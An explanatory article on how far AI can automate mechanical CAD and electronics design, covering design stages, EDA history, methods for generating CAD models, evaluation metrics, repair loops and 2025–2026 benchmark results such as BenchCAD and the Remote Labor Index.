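# Using AI to automate CAD and electronics design: what works now and how far away full automation is

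## What does hardware design involve, and what would full automation mean?

Hardware design means deciding the shapes, circuits and chips of a physical product and showing that they will work before a factory makes them. Engineers have done most of this on computers for decades. They use computer-aided design (CAD) software to define the exact geometry of parts and assemblies, and electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips and circuit boards. In the last few years, researchers and companies have begun to let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, operate some of these programs.

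A small product can show what hardware design involves. One example is a battery-powered sensor in a plastic case that measures the humidity of a storeroom and reports it by radio.

### From a need to a case and a circuit board

The project begins with requirements for measurement accuracy, radio range, cost and battery life. Engineers then divide the job among parts, and simple arithmetic settles many of the choices. A common coin cell holds about 220 milliamp-hours. To run for a year (8,760 hours) on one cell, the device can draw an average of only about 25 microamps, so the radio must sleep nearly all the time and many processors are ruled out. The engineers pass on a requirements document and a block diagram, with a budget of current, money and space for each block. If these documents misstate what the customer needs, no rule check can catch the mistake.

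A mechanical engineer then models the case. The usual method starts with a flat sketch of lines, arcs and circles. The engineer extrudes the sketch into a solid, adds or subtracts other solids, and rounds the edges. Baumeister, Bönsch and colleagues (2026) call this feature-based parametric modelling in *Learning-based 3D CAD model generation in mechanical engineering*. The software stores the dimensions, the geometric constraints (these two lines stay parallel, this hole stays centred) and the order of the operations as a parametric model. If the battery turns out 2 millimetres taller, the engineer changes one number and the software rebuilds the case around it. Many different sequences of operations can produce the same solid, as Baumeister and colleagues point out, and they do not all respond well to such a change.

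The software uses the parametric model to compute a boundary representation, or B-rep, which is an exact description of the solid's faces, edges and corners and how they join. A screw hole in a B-rep is a true cylinder. In a mesh, the usual format for 3D printing, the same hole is a ring of flat triangles, which a printer can use but an engineer can hardly edit. Designers therefore tend to keep an editable model and a separate file for printing. *ADESTI*, a portable air-quality monitor for operating theatres, was published with an editable model of the enclosure and separate print-ready files. Engineers can also write a part as a CAD program, which is code that builds the model when it runs. The survey by Baumeister and colleagues includes a short example, written with the Python library CadQuery, that makes a block of 47 by 29 by 31 units, stands a cylinder on its top face and cuts a rectangular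 section out of its side.

The engineer simulates the design before anyone cuts a mould. Software divides the case into thousands of small elements and calculates how it bends when it hits the floor, or how warm the battery gets in the sun. The engineer usually uses the results to decide on a change, such as a thicker wall or an extra rib, and that decision is only as good as the loads and material data they entered.

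Meanwhile, an electrical engineer draws the schematic, a diagram that shows the circuit's components and how their pins connect, but not their physical positions. Software can immediately check it for unconnected pins or two power outputs shorted together. The guide to KiCad, an open-source program for designing circuit boards, warns that this electrical rules check "cannot make sure that the design in the schematic will work". For example, it would not catch a resistor of the wrong value. It can also report errors in a correct circuit. In KiCad's tutorial, it reports two for a circuit with a battery, a resistor and a light, because the software does not recognise the battery as a source of power until the designer adds a flag.

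The engineer next lays out the printed circuit board (PCB), which holds the components and connects them with copper tracks. Each component needs a footprint, the pattern of copper pads that fits its pins. The engineer places these footprints and draws the tracks between them. Some positions are set by the case, such as those of connectors and buttons, and others by electrical needs, since certain capacitors have to sit close to the power pins they serve. Because the case and board constrain each other, the two engineers exchange 3D models. *An open-source, modular optoelectrical sensor for on-chip flow characterization in droplet-based microfluidics* provides a model of each board so that builders can check its fit in the two-part printed case. A design rules check then compares the layout with the schematic and with the limits of the factory's process, such as the smallest gap between two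 tracks. In KiCad's tutorial, dragging one resistor over a grounded area of copper causes six violations.

The factory receives a set of files. Gerber files hold the image of each layer of the board, drill files give the position of each hole, a pick-and-place file gives the position of each component, and a bill of materials lists what to buy. The published files for the device in *Design of a real-time energy monitoring system for profiling consumption* include all of these, along with the source CAD and the firmware, the software that runs on the device's processor.

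### When the product needs its own chip

Most sensors use chips from a catalogue. A company designs its own when no catalogue part meets the power budget, or when it expects to sell enough units to earn back the cost. Its engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog, to define what the chip does in each clock cycle, such as waking the radio if the timer has reached 60. They then verify the design, which means showing that it does what its specification says. They simulate the code against expected results and prove some properties mathematically. They may also load the design into an FPGA, a chip whose logic they can reconfigure, to test it without manufacturing anything.

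Logic synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of elementary gates and their connections, and physical design turns the netlist into positions and wires. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, a test of AI agents on this work, set out the steps:

- Floorplanning fixes the outline of the chip and the places of large blocks such as memories, often with much manual guidance.
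- Power planning lays out the grid that supplies current.
- Placement finds a legal position for every small standard cell.
- Clock tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal across the chip at nearly the same moment.
- Routing draws the remaining wires through several layers of metal.
- Late local fixes, known as engineering change orders, repair what still fails.

These steps depend on one another. Engineers may discover a poor floorplan only after routing, when a connection is too slow for the clock, and then have to redo the work from the floorplan onward. This is harder with larger designs. The designs that Li and colleagues use range from an elevator controller with 176 cells to an AI accelerator with almost 1.5 million.

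Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA). Software checks that every path meets its timing requirements, that the layout follows the factory's geometric rules, and that the layout matches the netlist. The company then sends the layout to the factory as a GDSII file. This step is called tape-out, and errors are far more expensive to correct after it.

### Prototypes, tests and release

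A design that passes every check on the screen must still go through trial builds before it becomes a product. Anna-Katrina Shedletsky, a former product design engineer who now runs a company that sells inspection systems to factories, describes the usual series in Instrumental's *EVT, DVT, PVT Stage Gate Definitions*. Teams first make ten or fewer prototypes to test individual ideas. An engineering validation build of 100 to 1,000 units then combines those ideas in the intended materials, and up to about 40% of the units may fail. A design validation build of 300 to 2,000 units uses production tooling, and a production validation build of 1,000 to 20,000 tests whether the line can run at full speed. These figures are for high-volume electronics, and a firm that hopes to sell 500 storeroom sensors would build far fewer.

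Most of the faults on Shedletsky's list either could have been caught earlier or were not in any file. Parts collide because an engineer missed an overlap in the CAD model. Connectors plug together but their pins do not match. Glue behaves inconsistently. Such faults can send the team back to an earlier stage to make a new decision. Release to manufacture means freezing the final drawings, board files, firmware, parts list and test limits.

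### What software automated before language models

Much of this work has long been automatic. Ivan Sutherland's doctoral thesis of January 1963, reissued as *Sketchpad* (2003), described a system that interpreted drawings made directly on a computer display. The related paper *Sketchpad, a Graphical Man-Machine Communication System* gives an example in which a user constrains two lines to be parallel and equal in length, and the computer adjusts them to fit. Design software has included constraint solvers of this kind for more than 30 years, according to Siemens' *Geometric constraint solving*. Many CAD vendors license the solver that Siemens now owns instead of writing their own.

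Chip designers drew logic and wires by hand until the mid-1970s. Logic synthesis and place-and-route programs took over as chips grew, and nobody could now position a million cells by hand. Circuit-board software gained autorouters, which draw the tracks once an engineer has placed the components. In the 1965 paper behind Moore's law, Gordon Moore predicted that automated procedures would have to lay out circuits too complex for people.

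Half a century later, DARPA, the US defence research agency, took that page as the motto for a group of programmes. In *Research Teams Selected to Lower Barriers to Modern System-on-Chip Design Announced* (2018), it named 11 teams that would try to remove people from layout. The programme, *Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets*, sought a compiler that would let users with no design training turn source code or a schematic into a finished layout in under 24 hours, for chips, chip packages and circuit boards. OpenROAD (2018), an open-source project with the same goal, added the harder condition of no loss of power, performance or area in its slides that year. The slides also listed as a technical challenge that humans "are in the loop for good reasons".

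DARPA's programme has ended, and part of its goal has been met. OpenROAD runs from RTL to GDSII without human intervention. Designers have used it for more than 600 tape-outs through sponsored and low-cost manufacturing programmes, in 130 and 180 nanometre processes that were new around 2000. It also supports processes down to 12 nanometres. Fully automated layout therefore predates the current wave of AI, at least for older processes. But it did not replace layout engineers. In June 2026, Li and colleagues still described a workflow in which engineers direct the tools through scripts and review the results.

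### Algorithms, learned optimisers and agents

Claims that "AI designed" a part or a chip can refer to very different software. A conventional router is an algorithm that applies a procedure written by programmers to any netlist it is given. A machine-learned optimiser varies tool settings or block positions and learns, from data or trial and error, which choices raise a numerical score, such as a weighted sum of timing, power and area. Someone has to supply both the score and the range of choices.

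A language-model agent starts from a goal in words. Over many steps, it runs tools, reads their reports and picks the next action. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, checks and work plan. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the older uses of AI to improving a wrench, and agents to automating the engineer who holds it.

In *OpenLayout* (2026), an agent built on a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took chip designs through the whole layout flow, with an average of 53 interactions with the electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Small and medium designs met their timing requirements with few or no rule violations. Larger designs still had violations, and some missed their timing requirements. The EDA tools still did the placing and routing, while the model did work an engineer would normally do, such as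 deciding what to run, reading the results, and trying again.

### A ladder of automation

Several groups have proposed levels of autonomy for this field, and EDA vendors have their own scales. Zang and colleagues' scale runs from L0, manual design, to L5, a system that improves itself while people only observe. *From Pragmas to Partners* (2026) also uses six levels, but for high-level synthesis, which translates ordinary program code into RTL. Its top level is a "Silicon Partner" that works across chip architectures and also improves the synthesis tools. Levels on different scales are hard to compare, and a system at a high level may automate only a small part of a product's design. For example, ChatEDA, an agent that runs the flow from RTL to GDSII, is at L4 on Zang and colleagues' scale, but someone has to write the RTL first.

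It is more useful to go by the design decisions that people still make. That gives a ladder of four rungs.

1. The system assists with a step. It explains an error from the rules check or suggests a resistor value, and the engineer does the work.
2. The system completes a step under review. It models the lid of the sensor's case, say, and an engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the result.
3. The system completes a stage from a specification. It receives a finished schematic and returns a board layout ready for the factory, or receives RTL and returns GDSII.
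4. The system takes a product from a stated need to a tested, manufacturable design with no human design decisions.

Only the fourth rung is full automation. A customer may still ask for a humidity sensor under 20 dollars, and a technician may still solder the prototypes and drop-test them, but AI makes every design decision, such as which battery to use and whether a cracked corner needs a thicker wall.

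To earn a place on the ladder, a system must produce output that passes the tests an engineer's work would have to pass. Independence alone is not enough, because a developer can easily let a weak system run unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as the developer's decision, which need not follow from what the agent can do. Judged by these tests, OpenROAD reached the third rung for some chips in older processes, without a language model.

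A capability is demonstrated when someone has done it at least once, offered when a company sells it or previews it to customers, and routine when engineers regularly use it in ordinary projects. Logic synthesis is routine, while the *OpenLayout* runs are a demonstration. A product launch or price list is enough to show that a tool is offered, but showing that it is routine requires evidence from users, such as surveys or counts of finished designs.

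## How does an AI system produce a CAD model?

An AI system can model a part, such as the lid of the sensor's case, in four ways. It can predict the sketches and extrusions that build the part, generate the faces and edges of the finished solid, write a program that builds it, or operate an ordinary CAD application. How much an engineer can change the model afterwards depends largely on which method the system uses.

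### Predicting sketches and extrusions

*DeepCAD* (Wu, Xiao and Zheng, 2021) treats a part's construction history like a sentence, with CAD commands in place of words. The commands are three curves (line, arc and circle) and one solid operation, extrusion, which also specifies whether the new body joins, cuts or intersects the existing one. For example, four lines and a circle followed by an extrusion make a plate with a hole.

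Each command becomes a list of 16 numbers, and each number takes one of 256 levels, so the neural network chooses from fixed values instead of estimating decimals. This protects exact relations such as perpendicular lines, which a small estimation error could leave at 89.7 degrees. When the network estimated continuous values instead, the median surface error nearly tripled. However, the levels limit precision. If they span a part 100 mm long, each step is about 0.4 mm, which is too coarse for many fits between parts.

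The original system learned to compress each known part into 256 numbers, then to generate new sets of numbers that it could decode into plausible parts, but it could not respond to a request. Later systems in the survey by Baumeister and colleagues produce similar sequences from text, photographs, 3D scans or engineering drawings.

An engineer can open such a sequence in CAD software, change a radius or a depth, and rebuild the part. But the format stores only positions and sizes, so it cannot record that a hole should stay centred. If the plate gets longer, the hole does not move to the new centre. The format also lacks fillets, or rounded edges, because a fillet command has to specify the edge it rounds, and that edge does not exist until the software has run the earlier commands. Even in a system that supports such commands, a small change to an early step can alter the edges, and a later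 command then fails because it refers to an edge that no longer exists.

### Generating faces and edges directly

Other systems skip the construction history and generate the B-rep directly. *AutoBrep* (2025) traces this approach to SolidGen, a 2022 system that predicts the corner points of a solid, then the edges that join them, then the faces that the edges enclose. BrepGen (2024) uses diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step, first from the faces and then from the edges and corners. Because these systems don't need the history, they can learn from much larger collections of finished parts.

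The hard part is closing the solid, because neighbouring faces must meet exactly along their shared edge and a small error leaves a gap. According to *BrepForge* (2026), early inaccuracies accumulate in multi-stage systems. *HiFi-BRep* (2026) shows typical faults in the output of earlier systems, including open shells, missing faces around holes and fillets, and stray slivers of material. Some newer systems write the whole B-rep as one sequence of symbols, but *TG-Diff* (2026) notes that a fixed set of symbols limits their precision.

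An engineer can save a sound B-rep as a STEP file, the standard exchange format, and use it for simulation or machining. But the file stores no editable dimensions, so to move a wall, the engineer has to push faces directly, which Baumeister and colleagues describe as often difficult and unreliable. Some software can reconstruct a command sequence from the solid. So far this works on relatively simple parts, and an engineer cannot determine from the solid alone which of many possible sequences the designer had in mind.

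### Writing a CAD program

General-purpose language models already write Python, so they can use a CAD library such as CadQuery without special training. CadQuery passes its commands to a geometry kernel, the software that computes the B-rep. This program makes a block of 40 by 20 by 10 mm with a 6 mm hole through it:

```python
import cadquery as cq

length, width, height = 40, 20, 10
hole_diameter = 6

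part = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, height)
    .faces(">Z")
    .workplane()
    .hole(hole_diameter)
)

cq.exporters.export(part, "block.step")
```

The first line loads the library, and the next two name the dimensions. `cq.Workplane("XY")` sets up a horizontal sketch plane, and `.box(...)` builds the block centred on it. `.faces(">Z")` selects the top face, the one furthest up the vertical axis. `.workplane()` starts a new sketch plane there. `.hole(...)` drills a hole at the centre of that plane, which goes all the way through the block because the program gives no depth. The last line saves a STEP file.

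If an engineer changes `length` to 50 and runs the program again, the hole stays in the middle. A program can preserve relations that a list of coordinates loses, but only if its author wrote them in. An AI model can also produce the same block with unexplained numbers scattered through the code, which makes the program much harder to modify. The STEP file contains only the finished solid, so anyone who wants to change a dimension also needs the program.

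Selecting faces and edges is a common source of errors. `">Z"` selects the top face of this block, but if an earlier line had added a peg on top, it would select the top of the peg instead. *CADForge* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this style of selection as one reason CadQuery programs can be correct Python but still fail or produce invalid geometry.

### Operating a CAD application

An agent can also work in the same CAD program that engineers use, for example through its programming interface. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an earlier system, Query2CAD, in which GPT-4 writes scripts for the open-source application FreeCAD and revises them using feedback from an image model. In Fusion 360 Gym, a training environment, an agent instead chooses one extrusion at a time and earns a reward as its solid gets closer to the target shape.

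The other way is for the AI model to operate the CAD software through its screen. The model receives a screenshot, returns a mouse click or keystrokes, and then receives the next screenshot. This gives it access to functions that have no programming interface, but a click a few pixels off can select the wrong edge.

Both methods can produce a native file with sketches, constraints and a list of features, which an engineer can edit as they would a colleague's file. Whether they do depends on the commands the agent chose. For example, a FreeCAD script can create a box as a feature with an adjustable length or as bare geometry with no length setting.

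### Measuring the result

Researchers usually compare a generated solid with a reference solid. One measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two solids share divided by the volume they cover together. Identical solids score 1, and solids that do not overlap score 0.

Suppose a model is asked for the block above and leaves out the hole. Its solid block has a volume of 40 × 20 × 10 = 8,000 mm³. The hole should have removed π × 3² × 10 ≈ 283 mm³, so the correct part has a volume of about 7,717 mm³. The correct part lies entirely inside the solid block, so the two share 7,717 mm³ and together cover 8,000 mm³:

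IoU = 7,717 / 8,000 ≈ 0.96

The score is close to perfect, but nobody can put a bolt through the part.

The execution rate is the share of generated programs that run without an error. *CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, the valid shape rate, which also requires the program to produce a valid solid. The block without a hole passes both tests.

Chamfer distance compares the surfaces of two solids. Software scatters thousands of points over each solid, measures the distance from every point to the nearest point on the other solid, and averages the results. For the missing hole, the average is only about 0.09 mm, because the wall of the hole makes up about 6% of the correct part's surface. Published values are hard to compare because some researchers square the distances, and Doris and colleagues found that studies differ in how many points they use and how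 they line up the two solids. Many studies also scale every part to the same size first, so a 10 mm box and a 100 mm box score the same. Barkley and colleagues measure in millimetres for this reason.

Constraint checks test each requirement directly, such as whether a hole exists, has the right diameter and is in the right place. *CAD-bench*, a set of 17 design tasks for language models, scores parts mainly this way. In tests of the scoring on deliberately faulty parts, a flange with none of its four bolt holes built successfully but scored 0.176 out of 1. A flange whose bolt circle was 1 mm too small scored 0.8. A perfect cube in the wrong position scored 0, although an IoU calculation that first lines it up with the reference solid would give it full marks. For gearboxes, the benchmark runs a simulation to check whether the gears transmit motion.

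Constraint checks come closest to what an engineer wants to know, but someone has to write them for each part, while IoU needs only a reference solid. This is one reason IoU and Chamfer distance remain common. Neither shows whether a bracket can carry its load, and testing that requires a simulation.

### Training on simple parts

AI models specialised for CAD need many example designs to train on, and the public ones are mostly simple. To build the DeepCAD dataset, Wu, Xiao and Zheng started with ABC, a collection of about a million designs by users of the web-based CAD program Onshape, and kept only the 178,238 made entirely with sketches and extrusions. Doris and colleagues report an average of 13 faces per part in the DeepCAD test set and 16 in that of Fusion 360 Gallery, a smaller collection, compared with seven for a block with one hole.

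Many later datasets add images or text to the DeepCAD parts, or translate them into CadQuery, and so keep the same bias. Others consist of randomly generated programs. Baumeister and colleagues know of only one public dataset, WHUCAD, that records construction the way industrial CAD systems do, with fillets, holes and references to particular edges. It has about 144,000 models. For *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts write generators for 106 families of industrial parts, such as springs and bevel gears. When they tested current AI models on these parts, the models often replaced the required operations with simple extrusions.

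Training usually starts with supervised learning. The model receives a description, image or scan together with a correct program, and learns to predict that program piece by piece. This teaches the syntax and common patterns, but the scoring is based on the program's text rather than the resulting geometry. In the block program, changing the hole diameter from 6 to 60 adds a single character but removes the entire block. The method also penalises a model for writing a different program that produces the same solid.

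Reinforcement learning scores the solid instead. In a common version, the model writes several programs for the same input, software runs them all, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Part of the reward in *From Intent to Execution* (2025) is 1 if the code runs and 0 if it does not. On its own, this would reward a model for answering every request with a plain box, so researchers also score the shape. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) uses IoU to learn from engineering drawings when the finished solid is available but there is no program to copy. In *cadrille* (2025), which builds CAD programs from several images of a part, reinforcement learning cut the share of invalid results from 7.7% to 0.1% in one comparison.

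A reward based on IoU barely penalizes a model for missing small features. Leaving out the bolt hole lowers the reward by less than 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a reward of 0.8 times the IoU plus 0.2 times the share of essential operations that appear in the program, with a penalty of −1 for code that cannot be parsed. Omitting an essential operation then lowers the reward even if it barely changes the IoU. Training with this reward improved results on familiar families of parts, but much less on families held back from training.

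### The repair loop, on one bracket

Engineers usually need several attempts to get a model right, and an AI agent can make several too. Barkley and colleagues built a system that uses Claude Sonnet to write CadQuery code and a stronger model, Claude Opus, to judge the result. For example, a user might ask for an L-shaped bracket made from 5 mm plate, 40 mm long, 20 mm wide and 30 mm high. The foot needs two 6 mm holes, 15 and 30 mm from the back, and the inside corner needs a 3 mm fillet.

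1. **Read the request.** The model turns the request into a plan that lists the components, the outer dimensions and the number and size of the holes.
2. **Write the code.** A second call to the model receives the plan, along with relevant entries from the CadQuery documentation, and writes the program.
3. **Run it.** Suppose the program rounds every edge by 3 mm instead of just the inside corner. Two such fillets do not fit on a plate 5 mm thick, so the kernel stops with an error. The model receives the error message and notes on similar failures, and corrects the selection. It gets up to three attempts at this.
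4. **Measure and render.** The program now runs. The kernel reports a valid solid with the right outer dimensions, but with 10 faces, one fewer than the bracket should have. Pictures from three angles show only one hole. The code has measured the positions from the middle of the foot instead of from the back, so one hole is in the wrong place and the other cuts through empty air beyond the end.
5. **Repair.** The judge describes the fault, the model corrects both positions, and the process returns to step 3. The system allows up to five rounds of this, and from the third it tells the model to consider a different way of building the part.

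In tests on 100 written requests, published in March 2026, the judge accepted 88 parts without geometric repair and the other 12 after one or two rounds of repair. The pictures mattered most for complicated parts. When the researchers withheld them from the judge, the mean Chamfer distance, which measures error in shape, rose from 1.42 to 49.68 on the 25 hardest parts. With only measurements to go by, the judge had accepted some parts that had a plausible volume and outer size but the wrong shape.

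Long loops can use many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), because the model has to reread its earlier work. CADForge, the system by Lu and colleagues, reconstructs an object from a single picture, one component at a time. It keeps a short table of the dimensions of finished components and looks up only the dimensions that the next component depends on. It used about 82,000 tokens per object, roughly a third as many as one comparable agent and a quarter as many as another.

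Researchers can also train a model to make repairs. In *IterCAD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into correct programs, such as a missing hole or a chamfer (a bevelled edge) in place of a fillet. They trained small models to fix each fault, or to stop if nothing was wrong, and then used reinforcement learning on whole sequences of up to four attempts. The models compare their code with the original drawing, but receive no measurements or pictures of their own result.

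The better of the two models, based on Qwen3.5-9B, reached an average IoU of 89.9% on its first draft and 91.6% after the last round. It had reached 57.4% with only the first stage of supervised training. Learning to repair therefore seems to have helped mostly by improving the first draft.

A loop can repair only the errors its checks detect. Barkley and colleagues requested a quadcopter frame, among other parts. The judge accepted the first attempt, which had an IoU of 0.985, but the frame had small gaps between the arms and the central hub. The gaps were hard to see from the three fixed camera angles, and the measurements did not detect them.

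## How well do AI systems do mechanical CAD work?

In tests published in 2026, the best AI models copy a single part's shape fairly well if they can look at their own result and correct it. They do much worse when the CAD model has to adapt to new dimensions or when parts have to work together. They still fail most paid projects, but their success rate has risen quickly.

### Copying a part from pictures

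BenchCAD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts in 106 families. About half of the families follow published standards, such as DIN 338 for the diameters of twist drills. Each program had to run within 30 seconds and produce a valid solid, and an expert had to approve a picture of the result. In the main task, an AI model receives pictures of a part from four sides and must write a program that builds it. The main score is the average IoU between the model's solid and the original. Software estimates the IoU by dividing both solids into small cubes.

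In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for more than ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models often recovered the rough outer shape but missed fine details or misread a design parameter. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest composite score of the general-purpose models, 0.318 out of 1. Models trained specially for CAD, mostly on extruded parts, scored well on overlap with the target shape (IoU) but handled operations other than extrusion poorly.

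The researchers also asked models a separate set of 2,400 numerical questions, each in two versions, one with pictures of the part and one with its program. Models did substantially better when they could read the program, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in seeing the shape correctly.

Later models gained most from being able to see their own work. Anthropic publishes BenchCAD scores in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. For the June 2026 card, Anthropic first tested its models without tools, so they wrote programs without seeing the shapes they produced. Mythos 5 scored an average IoU of 0.384 on almost the whole collection, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.273. Anthropic then gave the models Python and an image-cropping tool for a random sample of 1,000 parts, so they could run their programs, render the solids, compare them with the original pictures and try again.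 Mythos 5's score on this sample rose from 0.379 to 0.650. In September, Anthropic reported 0.843 for Fable 5.1.

| Model | System card | IoU without tools | IoU with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | June 2026 | 0.356 | 0.610 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.379 | 0.650 |
| Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.376 | 0.675 |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.437 | 0.843 |

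Changes in Anthropic's version of the test account for little of this rise. The original instructions swapped all four camera positions, and Anthropic corrected them before both rounds. In June it left out 26 parts whose reference programs failed to produce a STEP file. In September it also accepted solids that a program returned in a different CadQuery format, and it graded the last block of code in a reply instead of the first. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a system card and differ mainly in their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough check on the effect of these changes. Mythos 5 scored 0.650 with tools in June, and Fable 5 scored 0.675 under the September rules. That difference is much smaller than the rise from 0.675 to 0.843.

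Comparisons with other published scores are less reliable. The results Zhang and colleagues published in May could be too low if they used the faulty instructions for their own tests. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol covers all 17,900 parts instead of a sample, although Anthropic has found that scores on its samples are usually within 0.01 of the score on the full set. Anthropic's page for its next model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November, does not include BenchCAD in its results table.

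Many parts could be wrong despite an average of 0.843, since the block with the missing bolt hole scored 0.96. The scoring also ignores a part's orientation and overall scale, and IoU doesn't measure whether an engineer could modify the program. BenchCAD's developers have frozen this version and are preparing a second one for agents that use tools and revise their work over several turns.

CADBench, which Doris and colleagues also published in May 2026, is a different test despite its similar name. Many of its 18,000 objects are far more complex than those in older collections, with an average of 118 faces where faces can be counted. Models receive either pictures or a mesh, and some meshes contain deliberate noise. The researchers generated more than 1.4 million programs with eleven systems.

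Specialised models that started from a clean mesh did much better than general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, that started from pictures, partly because a mesh includes the back of the part, which a picture hides. Some specialised models did substantially worse when the pictures were in a different style from those they were trained on, which matters to an engineer rebuilding an old bracket from a photograph or a rough scan. Results were also worse for parts with more faces, and the ranking of the models depended on the measure used.

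### A valid solid and a usable model

A CAD program can run, produce a valid solid and still be useless to the next engineer. Singh and Dubey, in *CADEngBench*, measured how often this happens. They set 40 CadQuery tasks from 12 fields of engineering and checked the results at four levels:

1. The program runs and produces a valid solid.
2. The solid has the right geometry.
3. The model still works when someone changes its dimensions, and a constraint solver confirms that the required relations between dimensions hold.
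4. The design passes a calculation with physical formulas, of the kind that give the stress in a loaded beam.

CADCoder, an AI model specialised for CAD code, passed the first level on 39 of the 40 tasks, the third level on only 2, and the whole test on 1. A simple example of the fault is a hole that does not stay centred when the block gets longer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from early 2026, passed the whole test on 22 of 40 tasks, the best result among the five models. With so few tasks, its success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. But chance cannot explain the difference between 22 passes and 1. Training is a more likely explanation, since a program full of fixed coordinates can match a finished shape perfectly.

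When Singh and Dubey sampled several answers to a task, the leading commercial models improved but CADCoder did not. CADCoder's failures therefore look systematic, and an engineer could not fix them by running it again and picking the best result.

The amount of detail in the request mattered at least as much as the choice of model. With the least detailed prompts, 1 of 60 attempts passed the whole test, compared with 20 of 60 with the most detailed. A human designer given the vague version would probably ask about the load or the bolt size before drawing anything, but a system that has to return a program straight away can only guess.

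### Editing an existing design

Most CAD work involves changing an existing design, as McCarthy and Perrett (2026) point out in a study for Autodesk, which makes the CAD program Fusion. They asked professional designers to request changes to existing 3D models. The designers recorded their requests as videos with the model open in Fusion, so they could talk, rotate the part and draw on the screen. A second group of professionals then carried out the requests. This showed that other people could understand the requests and provided a human baseline.

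The researchers gave the same requests to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried several ways of connecting the models to CAD tools, including Python libraries and Fusion's own programming interface, and let each model inspect and refine its result up to ten times. In one example, GPT-5.2 followed the request perfectly, Gemini 3 Pro's design matched the general idea but had its wheels in an unexpected place, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nothing useful. Across all the requests, CAD experts judged even GPT-5.2 to be far behind the professional designers.

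All three models were released between September and December 2025, months before the study appeared in July 2026, so the gap may well be smaller now. The study also found that neither geometric scores nor ratings by AI models agreed strongly with the experts' ratings, and this finding should hold for longer. An editing tool can therefore improve on an automatic score without getting better at making the changes designers asked for.

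BenchCAD includes a narrower editing test in which the request is in writing and the model can read the original program. Zhang and colleagues collected 748 pairs of programs, before and after a change. Ordinary IoU would be misleading here, because most edits alter only a small part of the solid and a model could score well by doing nothing. The researchers therefore measure how much of the distance to the target the model covers:

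score = (IoU of result and target − IoU of original and target) / (1 − IoU of original and target)

They set negative scores to zero. Suppose the request is to drill a 6 mm hole through the 40 by 20 by 10 mm block. The original block already has an IoU of about 0.965 with the target, but a model that returns it unchanged scores 0. If the model drills a 4 mm hole, the IoU rises to about 0.980, but the score is only about 0.44.

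On this measure, the newer models in the May tests had nearly solved simple edits, such as replacing one number with another. They still had difficulty with edits that combined several steps, or that required calculating a new dimension from an old one and rebuilding the geometry around it. Some changed the requested feature but also altered parts of the CAD model that should have stayed the same.

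The models got most of their information from the written request. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a picture of the finished part, every model's score fell almost to zero, because a picture does not give exact dimensions. Adding pictures of the original part to the written request barely helped. However, the designers in the Autodesk study found it natural to point and draw, so a practical editing assistant would have to turn such gestures into exact numbers or ask for them.

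### Parts that fit together and move

Tests on single parts do not show whether a nut fits its bolt. *CAD-bench* also includes threaded pairs and working gear trains, and its software checks the thread profiles and simulates the gears. Without an agent harness, the best AI model scored 59.9% overall, and most models scored close to zero on the tasks that test function.

Agents that could run CAD software and revise their files did better overall, but they still often failed on the surfaces where parts meet and on details that follow a standard. A right-angle gearbox was especially hard. *CAD-bench* found that agents built one in 96.9% of attempts, but their average score for whether it worked was 4.0%.

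The geometry of gears helps explain this. The two gears need matching teeth, and their axes have to cross at the correct angle and distance. A small error in any of these can jam the gears or leave them spinning without touching. The same error hardly changes the look or volume of the gearbox, so an agent that checks its work with pictures can easily miss it. Simulating the motion would reveal the fault, and an agent could in principle run that simulation itself. The benchmark has only 17 tasks, too few for a precise success rate for assemblies in general, but a drop from 96.9% to 4.0% on the same object is large enough to take seriously.

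### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole commissions like those from real clients, with incomplete briefs, reference photographs and a mixture of files. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The fields include 3D modelling, CAD and architecture, as well as video, audio and data analysis. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200.

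The automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's files to be at least as good as those the paid professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic now lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects.

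| System | Published in | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some early reports gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted that run after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest at the time.

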